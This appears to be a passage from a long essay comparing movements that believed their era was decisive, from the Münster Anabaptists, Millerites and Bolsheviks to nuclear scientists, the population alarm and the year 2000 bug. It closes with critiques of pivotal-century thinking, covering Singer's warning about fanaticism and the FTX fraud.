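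The Anabaptists of Münster took power legally. Fischer (2004), in *Die Täufer in Münster (1534/35)*, a study of the city's law and constitution, explains that their sympathisers won a majority on the council in the regular election of 23 February 1534. The prince-bishop who ruled the territory began besieging the city the same day. Four days later the new council ordered everyone who refused baptism to leave, although the old council had twice promised religious tolerance in the previous month. The Anabaptists then abolished money within the walls and destroyed records of debts.

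Under the old constitution, guild leaders could veto the council's decisions and had to be heard before a guild member was arrested. These protections soon proved worthless. When a smith named Hubert Rüscher criticised Matthijs in public, the prophets condemned him to death for blasphemy. City officials accepted the sentence but objected that a public court should have tried him. Matthijs killed him anyway and went unpunished.

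Christ did not return at Easter. Matthijs led a few men out against the besiegers and died. Within days his successor, Jan van Leiden, had replaced the elected council with twelve elders and given the city a new purpose, to hold out indefinitely as God's chosen people. The elders made theft, gossip, grumbling and disobedience to parents punishable by death, though they sometimes spared people who repented. In July van Leiden persuaded them to let men take several wives, and in September he became king. The Mennonite encyclopedia article *Münster Anabaptists* (GAMEO, 1957) mentions a revolt led by Heinrich Mollenhecke, which van Leiden's side brutally put down. Mollenhecke was a former guild leader who, by one account, had protested about Rüscher's trial.

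These measures also had practical causes. Fischer points out that about 23 of the 33 rules in the elders' constitution dealt with military tasks, including the control of food. Expelling opponents reduced the risk of betrayal and left fewer people to feed. Even polygamy had a practical side, because there were two or three women for every man and the leaders wanted to bring women living alone under a household's control. But the siege doesn't explain why a prophet's word overruled a court.

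The bishop's army entered the city on 25 June 1535 with the help of a resident, Heinrich Gresbeck, and killed most of the men. Münster became Catholic again, which, according to GAMEO, would probably have happened eventually anyway. Catholics and Protestants used the episode to discredit all Anabaptists, including peaceful ones who had nothing to do with it. Most Anabaptists disowned the kingdom, according to the Anabaptist Mennonite Network's *The Fall of Münster*.

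Much of the evidence about life inside the walls comes from the kingdom's enemies. Gresbeck, who wrote the only account by a surviving resident, had betrayed the city. Suderman (2017) notes in *Sometimes It's the Place* that interpretations of the kingdom have tended to be judgmental and dismissive. The lurid details are therefore less certain than the order in which the city's institutions fell.

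### The Millerites and 22 October 1844

William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher from New York State, also expected Christ to return on a date he could work out from the Bible. The Book of Daniel mentions 2,300 days before the cleansing of a sanctuary. Miller took each day to mean a year and counted from 457 BC, when a Persian king issued a decree about Jerusalem. This gives 1843, or 1844 after correcting for the lack of a year zero. After two deadlines passed in the spring of 1844, a follower, Samuel Snow, calculated that Christ would return on 22 October.

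The Millerites, whose number historians often put at 50,000 or more, published newspapers and held huge camp meetings. Many left their churches or were expelled. As the day approached, some farmers left crops in the fields, and some shopkeepers closed their businesses or gave away their goods. On 23 October they had to go back to ordinary life, often poorer and with neighbours laughing at them. Other believers organised help for the destitute. Families could replace lost income, but not always a farm or a friendship, and children suffered from their parents' decisions.

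Miller admitted that he had been mistaken about the date but continued to expect Christ soon. Some of his followers decided that the date was right but that they had misunderstood the event. They said Christ had begun a new stage of his work in heaven, where nobody on earth could see it. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, calls this spiritualisation. Believers replace a visible event that failed to happen with an invisible one that nobody can disprove.

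The group that adopted this explanation became the Seventh-day Adventist Church, which formally organised in 1863 and now has more than 20 million members. Its members opened a health institute in Michigan in 1866, and the church now runs hospitals in many countries. These have helped patients whether or not the church is right about what happened in heaven in 1844. Other Millerites founded the smaller Advent Christian Church, which never accepted the explanation.

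### Does a failed prophecy strengthen belief?

The American psychologists Leon Festinger, Henry Riecken and Stanley Schachter argued in *When Prophecy Fails* (1956) that in movements like Miller's, and among people generally, clear evidence against a belief can make believers hold it more firmly and recruit more eagerly. Festinger called the discomfort of holding conflicting beliefs cognitive dissonance. Someone who has given up a job for a prophecy finds it painful to admit the mistake, and each new convert makes the prophecy seem more credible. The psychologists expected this response only from people who held the belief deeply, had done something for it that was hard to undo, could not deny that events had refuted it, and had other believers to support them.

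The main evidence in *When Prophecy Fails* was a small group around Dorothy Martin, a housewife near Chicago. Martin said that beings from space had warned her of a flood on 21 December 1954 and would rescue her followers in flying saucers. Leon Festinger, his fellow psychologists and their paid observers joined the group under false pretences. According to the book, Martin's followers did little recruiting before the flood was due. When no saucer came, she announced that the group had spread so much light that God had called off the flood. Her followers, who had refused most interviews, now contacted the press themselves.

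Kelly (2025), in *Debunking “When Prophecy Fails”*, used Festinger's newly unsealed papers to show that much of this account is false. The group had been recruiting for months. In August 1954 Charles Laughead, a doctor and one of Martin's main followers, sent the prophecy to more than fifty editors and publishers. The book says apparently none published it, but Kelly found it in a magazine's September issue. Laughead lost his job in December for promoting Martin's teachings too aggressively. The group soon broke up, and in 1955 Martin told an editor that she hadn't really expected the spacemen to pick her up physically. The book, published a year later, still presented her faith as unshaken.

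The researchers also influenced what they were studying. Riecken was a psychologist pretending to believe, but Martin's followers called him Brother Henry and treated him as a spiritual authority. On the crucial night he mocked Martin's first attempt to explain the failure and walked out. Laughead followed him, and Riecken asked for help with his doubts. Laughead answered that he had "cut every bridge" and could not let himself doubt. Riecken then went back inside and declared that his doubts were gone. Only after that did Martin write the message about the cancelled flood, which is the book's best-known example of believers saving their faith.

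Kelly is most convincing about the early recruiting and the interference, because the researchers' own notes record both. His claim that belief in the prophecy died is harder to establish. He infers it partly because Martin and the Laugheads didn't defend the prophecy in their later writings. He also counts Laughead's 1955 suggestion that perhaps "it was our spirits that were lifted" as backing down, but it looks much like spiritualisation. Martin also kept the outlook behind the prophecy for the rest of her life, although her group broke up and abandoned its date within weeks. She continued to report messages from space, and Melton opens his article with one from 1985 that again warns of floods.

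Scholars also disagree about how movements usually fare. Melton argues that most survive a failed prophecy because their members also share friendships and other beliefs. He points out that *When Prophecy Fails* says the Millerites had virtually disappeared by spring 1845, although several million Adventists today belong to churches that grew out of the movement. Kelly (2025), in *Failed Prophecies Are Fatal*, replies that surviving groups are easier to find, and that even in the published cases the most common outcome is that the group dies. Two of the five groups Melton cited as survivors had collapsed immediately. Kelly also finds that groups fare better if they base their prophecies on a widely accepted authority such as the Bible, which fits the contrast between Miller's followers and Martin's.

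The theory of cognitive dissonance doesn't depend on Martin's group. In QOSHE's *Cognitive Dissonance and Journalism* (2026), psychologists who study the theory reply that thousands of experiments support it, and that it never implied belief would always grow stronger or last for ever. In one experiment, Christians who accepted an article denying that Jesus was the son of God became more convinced afterwards that he was. But a large 2024 replication supported the theory only in part. People who wrote an essay against their own opinion moved towards the essay's position, as the theory predicts, but those given more choice about writing it didn't move further, although the theory predicts that they would. The psychologists blame the design of that test.

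We can therefore reasonably expect that some people will defend a belief for which they have sacrificed a great deal, but not that a movement will recruit harder after its forecast fails. Studies of Jehovah's Witnesses, who have named several dates, found that their recruiting suffered.

### Preparing the millennium

Miller expected Christ to return before the millennium, the thousand years of peace that the Bible describes. Many other American Protestants of the 1830s thought Christ would return afterwards, once Christians had made the world fit for him. They saw reform as a way to bring the millennium closer. The revivalist Charles Finney said in 1835 that if the church did its duty, the millennium might come to America in three years.

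Finney's converts and their allies founded societies against drink, slavery and other sins. Theodore Weld, one of those converts, trained speakers for the American Anti-Slavery Society, which had about 250,000 members by 1838. Its members held meetings, posted pamphlets to the South and sent so many petitions to Congress that the House refused to discuss them for eight years. The temperance societies persuaded people to sign a pledge to give up alcohol. Historians estimate that the average adult drank about 7 gallons of pure alcohol a year in 1830 and less than 2 in 1845.

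These reformers shared the belief but disagreed about what to do first. Finney detested slavery, but in 1836 he warned Weld that the abolitionists were heading for a civil war, and urged him to make abolition part of a general revival of religion. Weld kept slavery at the centre of his work. Some Southern ministers also looked forward to a millennium on earth, and thought it would include slavery.

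The millennium didn't come, but slavery ended in 1865, and some 4 million people who had been enslaved in 1860 were free. The reformers didn't achieve this alone. Enslaved people resisted and escaped, Quakers and free Black Americans had campaigned for decades, and ending slavery took a war that killed at least 620,000 soldiers. Finney had been right about the danger. Yet few people would now say the abolitionists should have waited, because slavery was a terrible wrong whether or not the millennium was near.

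Temperance had a more mixed record. Anyone who regretted signing a pledge could start drinking again, but from the 1850s campaigners increasingly sought laws against alcohol. By the time national Prohibition began in 1920, many of its supporters did not care about the millennium. Gangs grew rich, and some people died from drinking poisonous industrial alcohol. Voters turned against the policy, and a constitutional amendment repealed it in 1933.

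These reformers could also do harm without controlling a government. Lyman Beecher, a leading preacher and temperance campaigner, thought the millennium might begin in America and feared that Catholic immigrants would prevent it. In August 1834 he gave anti-Catholic sermons in Boston, and the following night a mob burned down a convent in nearby Charlestown. Historians disagree about how much his sermons contributed, since the mob had its own grievances.

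### Waiting for the world revolution

The Bolsheviks, who seized power in Russia in November 1917, expected workers in richer countries to follow them soon. In theory they needed this, because Marxists generally thought socialism required advanced industry, and most Russians were peasants. In March 1918 Lenin told his party that they were doomed without a revolution in Germany. A year later Grigory Zinoviev, head of the new Communist International, predicted that all Europe would be communist within a year, but in 1920 he conceded that it might take two or three years.

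As with Finney and Weld, people who shared the expectation drew opposite conclusions from it. Germany was demanding a huge part of the old Russian Empire in return for peace. Nikolai Bukharin wanted to fight a revolutionary war because he expected German workers to rise soon. Lenin wanted to sign because the rising might come too late to save their government. Lenin won the argument, and in the Treaty of Brest-Litovsk Russia gave up territory with about a third of the empire's people. The decision proved partly reversible, because the treaty lapsed when Germany lost the war eight months later.

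After the Red Army drove back a Polish invasion in 1920, Lenin sent it towards Warsaw, hoping to spread revolution to Poland and then Germany. Polish workers mostly defended their country, and the Red Army suffered a crushing defeat.

Inside Russia, the Bolsheviks had already removed most of the institutions that could restrain them. They won about a quarter of the vote for a Constituent Assembly and closed it in January 1918 after a single sitting. They created a secret police and drove rival socialists out of the soviets, the workers' councils in whose name they ruled. Armed squads took grain from peasants to feed the cities and the army. The seizures, drought and war together led to a famine in 1921 and 1922 that killed about 5 million people.

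The Bolsheviks justified some of these measures on grounds other than world revolution. Lenin defended closing the assembly by saying that the soviets were a higher form of democracy, and much of the violence took place during a civil war in which the Bolsheviks' enemies also massacred people. But expecting rescue from abroad made it easier to rule without the consent of most Russians, because the Bolsheviks believed their government only had to survive until Germany's workers came to its aid.

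The wider European revolution that the Bolsheviks expected never came. In 1921 Lenin reversed the policy of seizing peasants' surplus grain and let them sell it again, but people had already died as a result of the seizures. The same year's party congress banned organised factions, which later helped Stalin to silence his critics. In 1924 Stalin announced that Russia could build socialism alone. In 1931 he said that the country must catch up with its rivals within ten years or be crushed. His government had already begun to force peasants onto collective farms, and at least 5 million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933. The one-party state lasted until 1991.

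### Was power the difference?

Believers did the worst harm in Münster and Russia, where they could force others to obey and had removed anyone who could stop them. The Millerites mostly hurt themselves and their families. This suggests that unchecked power contributed more to the harm than the belief did, but the effects of the two are hard to separate in these cases.

In Münster, the bishop's soldiers almost certainly killed far more people than the prophets did. Bernd Knipperdolling, the kingdom's executioner, admitted to beheading 11 or 12 people, according to Fischer, while the soldiers killed most of the men in a city that had held about 2,000 the previous summer. The bishop didn't think the world was about to end, but unchecked power is dangerous in anyone's hands. Believers who face a real threat have an additional excuse to seize it. The belief that their time was decisive also gave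 these movements a reason to treat criticism as an attack on God or the revolution.

Coercion wasn't always harmful. It took an army to free most of the people enslaved in the South, but Congress and the voters could still restrain Lincoln, who commanded it and had to win reelection during the war. Prohibition was a bad use of coercion, but the same kind of restraints allowed people to repeal it.

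The lasting good came from work that was worth doing even if the belief was false, such as ending slavery and treating the sick. The justification for requisitioning grain to keep a government in power until Germany's workers rose depended on the forecast that they would. Abandoning crops also made sense only if the belief was true, though that mistake harmed far fewer people.

Leaders with power could also survive being wrong more easily. Many of Miller's followers left when his date passed, but van Leiden and Stalin ruled people who could not easily leave, so each could give the movement a new purpose and carry on. Naming a date or a trigger in advance is therefore a weak safeguard if the people who named it can also decide what happens when the prediction fails.

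## How did scientists' movements that thought their time decisive fare?

Miller, the Bolsheviks and the prophets of Münster are easy to dismiss because they relied on scripture or Marxist theory. Scientists and engineers have also believed that they had only a few years to prevent a disaster, but they had measurements to support this belief, and some of their forecasts came true. Physicists feared an atomic bomb, biologists feared famine, and programmers expected computers to fail on 1 January 2000.

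### Szilard's attempt to keep fission secret

In 1933 Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had recently fled from the Nazis to England, thought of the nuclear chain reaction. If one particle could make an atomic nucleus give off two more, and each of those did the same, the process would multiply and release enormous energy. In 1935, according to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, Szilard proposed that physicists show dangerous results only to colleagues in England, America and perhaps one or two other countries. He expected people to think action "premature" until it was too late. Leading British physicists thought his chain reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanisms he was then considering.

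In January 1939 Szilard, by then in New York, learned that German chemists had split uranium. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep work on fission secret. Fermi answered, "Nuts!" Both men wanted to be conservative. Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely danger, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the danger was real and taking precautions.

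Szilard also wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, saying he might later send a cable about secrecy. Weeks passed without one, and in March Joliot's team published evidence that splitting uranium releases neutrons, which could keep a chain reaction going. Szilard and his friends then made a more detailed proposal. Laboratories outside the dictatorships would share results privately, and journals would receive papers as usual but delay printing them, so that nobody lost credit for a discovery. Prominent British physicists agreed to help, and Fermi reluctantly accepted a delay because most of his colleagues wanted one.

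The French refused. They believed in open science, doubted that everyone would keep to the agreement, and needed money to develop nuclear power, which they thought was much closer than a bomb. They had also seen an American press release that wrongly implied the discovery was already public. In April they published an estimate that each fission releases three or four neutrons. Physicists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, which began to support research. This is an example of the unilateralist's curse, since one group that thought publication harmless could end the secrecy for everyone.

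Secrecy worked better in 1940. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him to withhold a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, but he complied when a senior colleague asked. The measurement meant that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor without stopping the chain reaction. German scientists later measured carbon incorrectly and turned to deuterium, a rare form of hydrogen they could never get enough of. In June two Berkeley physicists published a crucial step towards making plutonium because they hadn't seen the work's connection to fission. The protests that followed helped the physicist Gregory Breit persuade American journals to send him sensitive papers before printing them. Weart concludes that scientists can censor themselves if the danger is deadly enough, though it took a world war to persuade them.

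### The race against a German bomb

Szilard's fear of a German bomb led him both to hide knowledge and to help start the American bomb project. He wrote the letter that Albert Einstein signed in 1939 urging the United States to begin work on a bomb, according to the Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016).

That fear was reasonable at first. The historian Mark Walker writes that the German and American projects had achieved similar results by the summer of 1942. But the German army had already decided the research could not influence the war and had handed it to a civilian agency. The Americans then invested heavily in factories and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos, while the war made research in Germany increasingly difficult. Germany never separated the uranium isotopes or built a working reactor. The German physicist Werner Heisenberg had won support for his research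 partly by arguing that the Americans were probably working on a bomb, so fear of the other side's work helped sustain both projects.

In 1943 the Allies launched a mission to find out how close Germany was to building an atomic bomb. According to the Nuclear Museum, the evidence was clear by 1944 that Germany had not come close. The Allies continued their own bomb project even though the original reason for the race was gone.

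Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist at Los Alamos, had joined the atomic bomb project to deter Hitler from using such a weapon. He recalls in *Rotblat Account* that in March 1944 General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, remarked that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviets. When Rotblat learned late that year that the Germans had abandoned their project, he asked to leave. Security officers produced a file accusing him of spying, which he refuted. They forbade him to tell colleagues why he was going, so he had to pretend he was leaving out of worry for his wife in Poland.

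Many of Rotblat's colleagues had also joined the project because of Germany. Some told him they stayed because they wanted to see whether their calculations were right, and would join the debate about using the bomb after the test. Others wanted to wait until Japan had surrendered, or feared for their careers. Rotblat thought most scientists were content to let others decide how their work was used. He left because Germany had failed to build a bomb, while people around him kept finding later events to wait for. His departure didn't slow the project, and the ban on discussing his departure prevented his example from influencing anyone.

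On 1 June 1945 a government committee concluded that the United States should bomb Japan as soon as possible and without warning, according to the Nuclear Museum's *The Franck Report* (2017). Ten days later seven scientists in Chicago, including Szilard, objected in a secret memorandum. That memorandum, *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945), proposed demonstrating the bomb to representatives of the United Nations on a desert or barren island.

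They argued against a surprise attack whether or not countries could agree to control the bomb. If agreement was possible, an attack would destroy the trust it required. If agreement was impossible, an attack would start an arms race immediately, although the United States would benefit from delaying the race and extending its lead. But the second argument also counts against a public demonstration, which would reveal that the bomb worked. Someone who thought a race was inevitable should have wanted to keep the bomb secret for as long as possible.

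Franck and colleagues expected other countries to need three or four years to overcome the American head start. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. The forecast was good, but Secretary of War Henry Stimson and his advisers, among them the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, found the group's advice unpersuasive, according to Arms Control Wonk (2011). The bombs dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in August 1945 killed between 110,000 and 210,000 people by the end of that year.

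### Control, threats and conversation

Once the public knew about the bomb, scientists organised to demand international control of atomic energy and won surprisingly wide support. In June 1946 the American negotiator Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would control dangerous nuclear work and punish violators, with no country having a veto. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was in place, but the Soviet Union wanted the weapons banned first.

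The talks had failed by the end of the year. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, call the failure "overdetermined" because the two countries distrusted each other and had conflicting interests around the world. They warn that this is a single case and that one large shock could have changed the outcome. The case is therefore better evidence of the obstacles to such an agreement than of how likely one is.

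The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought the United States should use its atomic monopoly while it lasted. In December 1947 he proposed that Western countries form an alliance, invite the Soviet Union to join, and threaten war if it refused. Perkins (1994), in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, points out that Russell usually expected the threat to work, so his position differed from simply calling for war. But in a private letter of May 1948, Russell wrote that he did not think the Russians would yield without war. Lackey, in *Reply to Perkins on "Conditional Preventive War"*, maintains that Russell did call for preventive war, while *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* defends the threat as a strategy for preventing war.

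Russell's policy was extremely dangerous even if the threat would probably have succeeded. If there was a 20% chance that the Soviet Union would refuse, carrying out the policy meant accepting a 20% chance of war. In November 1948 he told an audience that if Soviet aggression continued, the choices were war before the Soviets had the bomb, a much worse war afterwards, or submission. Because he believed the chance to act would soon pass, he overlooked the possibility that two hostile countries could both have the bomb for decades without fighting each other directly.

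Russell later worked with Rotblat on a less dramatic approach. In 1957 scientists from both sides of the Cold War met in Pugwash, Canada, for the first of the Pugwash conferences. Participants could discuss proposals without committing their governments, then report to officials at home.

Karnofsky (2019), in *History of Philanthropy Literature Review*, summarises research that links the Pugwash meetings especially to the 1963 Limited Test Ban Treaty, which prohibited nuclear tests except underground, and the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited defences against missiles. People closely involved in both negotiations gave Pugwash some of the credit. Pugwash had very little money. In 1963 its American branch wanted a budget of $50,000, perhaps $500,000 in 2019 money, and in most years it had about half that.

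The conferences' effect is hard to judge. Kraft, Nehring and Sachse (2018), in *The Pugwash Conferences and the Global Cold War*, note that many records remain classified and that informal influence leaves little evidence. They credit political scientist Matthew Evangelista with highlighting Pugwash's role in preparing the 1972 treaty and the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles. Some critics saw the scientists as unwitting tools of Soviet foreign policy.

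Evangelista (2023), in *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War*, quotes a 1972 Soviet assessment that traces six treaties to Pugwash proposals. The assessment comes from the papers of Mikhail Millionshchikov, a leading Soviet participant, who had reason to give Pugwash generous credit. Evangelista also lists other causes, including the cost of the arms race, memories of the Second World War and the rough equality of the two arsenals. The Pugwash conferences probably helped leaders who already had reasons to agree. They didn't end the arms race, and the world's nuclear stockpiles kept growing until the mid-1980s. The United States left the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002 and the 1987 Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in 2019.

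### The population bomb

In 1968 the Stanford biologist Paul Ehrlich published *The Population Bomb*, which sold about 2 million copies. He predicted that in the 1970s "hundreds of millions of people are going to starve to death", no matter what emergency programmes anyone started. He also wrote that India could not possibly feed 200 million more people by 1980.

Famines killed several million people in the 1970s, mostly in places where war or government policy made hunger worse. The world's death rate fell from about 13 per 1,000 people in 1968 to about 10 in 1980. India's population grew by more than 150 million over the same period without the catastrophe Ehrlich expected.

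Ehrlich had reason for alarm, since the world's population was growing by about 2.1% a year, fast enough to double in 33 years. But growth was at its peak when the book appeared and slowed afterwards as families had fewer children. In 2009 Ehrlich and his wife Anne, who had helped write the book, said that perhaps its most serious flaw was that it had been too optimistic about the future.

Governments and foundations had started to act before 1968. In 1965 President Lyndon Johnson told the United Nations that less than $5 spent on population control was worth $100 spent on economic growth. During India's droughts of the mid-1960s, he released food aid in small instalments to press the Indian government to improve farming and expand family planning. The United States became the largest funder of birth control in poor countries, and the World Bank lent India money for its population programme.

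Much of this money paid for contraception that people wanted. But Ehrlich also argued that the United States should have encouraged an Indian proposal to sterilise every man with three or more children, which he called "coercion in a good cause".

In June 1975 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi declared an emergency, jailed opponents and censored the press. Her government announced a new population policy the following April, arguing that India couldn't wait for education and economic development to lower the birth rate. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, pushed officials to sterilise as many people as possible. Teachers and other public employees had to meet quotas for bringing people in to be sterilised or risk losing pay. Some authorities denied licences, housing or other benefits to people who refused the operation, and in some villages the police rounded men up.

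Doctors sterilised about 2.6 million people in the year to March 1976 and more than 8 million the following year, nearly twice the official target of 4.3 million. A government inquiry recorded 1,774 deaths linked to the operations. Surgeons can sometimes reverse a sterilisation, but few of these people could expect to get that surgery.

Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost. Her party won none of the 85 seats in Uttar Pradesh, one of the states where the sterilisation campaign had been harshest. Doctors performed fewer than a million sterilisations the following year. China's one-child policy, by contrast, began around 1980 and lasted until 2015, and Chinese citizens could not vote out the government responsible.

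Birth rates could fall without coercion. In the Indian state of Kerala, where most women could read and health care was relatively good, the average number of children per woman fell from 3.0 in 1979 to 1.8 in 1991. In China, which used coercion, the average fell from 2.8 to 2.0 over the same years.

The fear of famine also led people to grow more food. The Rockefeller Foundation had supported crop research in Mexico since the 1940s, and the American scientist Norman Borlaug bred short, sturdy wheat there that could carry more grain without falling over. India imported 18,000 tonnes of seed of this wheat in 1966. India's wheat harvest rose from about 12 million tonnes in 1965 to 20 million in 1970.

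Borlaug shared much of Ehrlich's fear. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he warned that the new crops had given the world only a few decades to slow population growth. But his work would have been useful even if no famine had been coming. The economists Robert Evenson and Douglas Gollin estimated in 2003 that without the improved crops, people in developing countries would have had 13 to 14% fewer calories each. The new farming also used more fertiliser and depleted groundwater in some areas, but farmers and governments could still change those practices.

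### The year 2000 problem

To save computer memory, programmers had long stored years as two digits, so many programs would read 2000 as 1900. In 1993 the engineer Peter de Jager warned of disaster in an article, "Doomsday 2000". Unlike Miller or Ehrlich, he had a date that nobody could dispute and a fault that anyone could test for by moving a computer's clock forward. When Chrysler did this at a car factory in 1997, the security system shut down and nobody could get out.

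Estimates of worldwide spending on Y2K repairs range from about $300 billion to $600 billion, of which roughly $100 billion was spent in the United States. American and Russian officers sat together in Colorado over the new year to make sure neither country mistook a computer fault for a missile attack.

Very little went wrong. Planes flew, banks opened and the power stayed on. A fault interrupted data from some American spy satellites for several days. A laboratory computer in Sheffield, England, miscalculated the risk of Down's syndrome for more than 150 pregnant women, which was serious for the families affected.

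Many people concluded that the repairs had worked, while others thought the danger had been exaggerated. Italy, Russia and South Korea had done much less than the United States and Britain, yet they had few problems. Only 28% of American schools had their most important systems ready by September 1999, and about 1.5 million small American businesses had made no repairs. On 3 January 2000, the first working day of the year, the federal agency for small businesses received around 40 calls about computer problems, roughly the normal number.

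This evidence is stronger than the evidence for the other cases because it includes people who ignored the warning. But they may have been safe partly because others had acted. Small businesses often used standard software that its makers had already corrected, and countries that started late could learn from earlier repairs. Big banks had old custom programs, and none of the banks left everything unrepaired, so the evidence doesn't show what would have happened if one had.

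The repairs could have been worthwhile overall even if many were a waste. Suppose 1,000 organisations each spend $1 million, and 50 of them would otherwise have suffered $100 million each in damage. Together they spend $1 billion and prevent $5 billion in losses. But if all 50 are among 200 large banks and utilities, the other 800 organisations have spent $800 million for nothing. Schools and small businesses had few serious problems, which suggests that they could have waited and fixed faults as they appeared, but it doesn't show that banks could have done the same.

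### Seven cases compared

| Movement | Was the belief right? | Could people undo the action? | Who could object? | What resulted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Münster | No | Laws, but not killings | Almost nobody in the city | Executions, a siege and a massacre |
| Millerites | No | Mostly, though some lost farms or friends | Anyone, and members could leave | Hardship for believers; later, churches and hospitals |
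| American reformers | Not about the millennium | Pledges and Prohibition, but not a war | Voters, Congress and churches, but not enslaved people | Help in ending slavery; a failed ban on alcohol |
| Bolsheviks | Not about a Europe-wide revolution | Some policies, but not deaths | Few people after 1918 | Famine and a one-party state |
| Nuclear scientists | Yes about the bomb, but not about how close Germany was by 1944 | Not the bombings or the spread of knowledge | Insiders in secret; the public only after Hiroshima | Two destroyed cities, an arms race and some treaties |
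| Population alarm | Not about famine in the 1970s | Crop choices, but rarely sterilisations | Few Indians safely until the 1977 election | Millions of sterilisations under pressure; larger harvests |
| Year 2000 problem | Yes about the fault; its likely damage is disputed | Yes, except for the money spent | Anyone | Few failures and some wasted repairs |

The nuclear scientists were right, but they still contributed to an outcome that some of them tried to prevent. They understood the weapon better than the politicians did, but by the time they objected, the government owned the project and could keep their objections secret. The programmers who warned about the year 2000 bug did not need power over the government, because each organisation could decide for itself whether to make repairs.

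Fear of famine led some people to crop research and others to forced sterilisation, so we can't infer much from the fear itself about whether an action helped. It is more useful to ask whether the people most affected could refuse. A farmer could decline Borlaug's seed much more easily than a poor man in Uttar Pradesh could refuse a vasectomy in 1976.

### The cases that history leaves out

The main forecast failed in five of the seven cases, but seven cases are too few to show how often people are right to think their time decisive. Even if these were a random sample of all such movements, the true failure rate could plausibly be from about 29% to 96% (the 95% confidence interval).

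The cases in the table aren't a random sample. People remember failed prophecies because they are strange and forced sterilisation because it was cruel, but they are less likely to think of a warning that led to a dull, successful response. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that gases used in spray cans and refrigerators could destroy the ozone layer, and in 1987 governments agreed to restrict them. Adding that case would make scientific alarms look better. Someone else could also fill in the table differently, for example by treating Pugwash and the Manhattan Project as separate movements.

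A disaster that killed everyone would leave nobody to write about it. Suppose 100 civilisations each receive a warning of extinction, and half of the warnings are true. If half of the civilisations with true warnings fail to prevent the disaster, 25 die out. Of the 75 that survive, 50 had false warnings, so their historians will find that two thirds of warnings were false, when the real share was half. If they also mistake the 25 disasters that were prevented for false alarms, they will conclude that every warning was false.

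Nuclear weapons raise a similar problem. Rotblat (1999), in *Science and Humanity at the Turn of the Millennium*, said that the world had come very close to catastrophe several times and had survived because the leaders involved were sane. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% in each of the 77 years since the first Soviet test, there would still have been a 46% chance of avoiding one. The absence of nuclear war is therefore only weak evidence that the scientists overestimated the danger.

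Historians could reduce the bias by choosing cases before looking at how they ended, for instance by listing every disaster that leading newspapers warned of in a particular year. They would then find more forgotten false alarms and quiet successes, but still no disasters that nobody survived.

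## Does the belief license recklessness?

The Bolsheviks seized grain and Indian officials pressed men into sterilisation partly because they thought they had no time for gentler methods. Critics fear that believing this century is pivotal could lead people to excuse similar acts. They also say that fear of a future catastrophe takes attention and money from people who are suffering now, and that the belief suits the companies building AI. And they complain that believers write too loosely and dramatically for anyone to test their claims. Each charge depends on different evidence, so a reader could accept one and reject the others.

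### Can high enough stakes excuse anything?

The most serious charge came from Peter Singer, a philosopher whose work on poverty helped inspire effective altruism. After reading one of Karnofsky's essays, he warned in *The Hinge of History* (2021) that if people treat extinction as the overriding concern, other problems can seem almost insignificant, and "almost anything" that raises the odds of survival can seem justified. He cited Marx, whose vision of communism gave Lenin and Stalin an excuse for their crimes. Singer did not think today's believers would accept atrocities, but he pointed out that Marx had never imagined a government terrorising people in his name.

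Arithmetic shows why he was worried. Suppose a fraud does as much harm as 10,000 deaths, and its proceeds lower the risk of extinction by one in a billion. If 10<sup>16</sup> people could live in the future, the fraud saves 10 million lives in expectation. Someone who counted only expected lives would approve, even if the fraud did a hundred times as much harm. Any limit on the harm they would accept has to come from somewhere else, such as a duty not to steal, or doubt that the money would have that effect.

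Singer advised people to choose ways of reducing extinction risk that also help those alive now or soon. He thought that helping people escape poverty and get an education was about as likely to improve the long-run future as almost anything else, and worth doing even if this isn't a critical time. An essay from an ethics centre, the Prindle Institute (2022), uses his argument to answer the fear of fanaticism. But one reader of Singer's essay thought it extremely unlikely that fighting poverty reduces extinction risk as much as targeted work such as AI safety research. If that reader is right, following Singer's advice means giving up some expected benefit to guard against fanaticism, which may be sensible but is not a trade a fanatic would accept.

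### Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX

Critics' main example is Sam Bankman-Fried, who founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and was once the public face of effective altruism. In *Anthropic’s IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, Torres (2026) says that MacAskill had lunch with Bankman-Fried in 2012 and persuaded him to "earn to give", or take a highly paid job in order to donate. Torres, who calls the movement a dangerous cult, thinks Bankman-Fried learned from it that consequences matter and moral integrity does not.

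Bankman-Fried's statements give this some support. In 2022 Tyler Cowen asked him about a game with a 51% chance of doubling the world's value and a 49% chance of destroying everything. Bankman-Fried said he would play, with some caveats, and would keep playing. Each round multiplies the expected value by 1.02, so ten rounds raise it by 22%. But the chance that anything survives ten rounds is 0.51<sup>10</sup>, or about 0.1%. Caroline Ellison, who ran his trading firm, Alameda Research, testified that he thought rules against lying and stealing had no place in his utilitarian morality.

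In November 2023 a New York jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. He had let Alameda take FTX customers' deposits, which went on investments, loan repayments, property and political donations. Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison in March 2024, after finding that customers had lost $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and Alameda's lenders $1.3 billion. Kaplan also found that Bankman-Fried had lied on the witness stand. The judge said Bankman-Fried knew that what he did was criminal, and regretted making a bad bet on the chance of getting caught.

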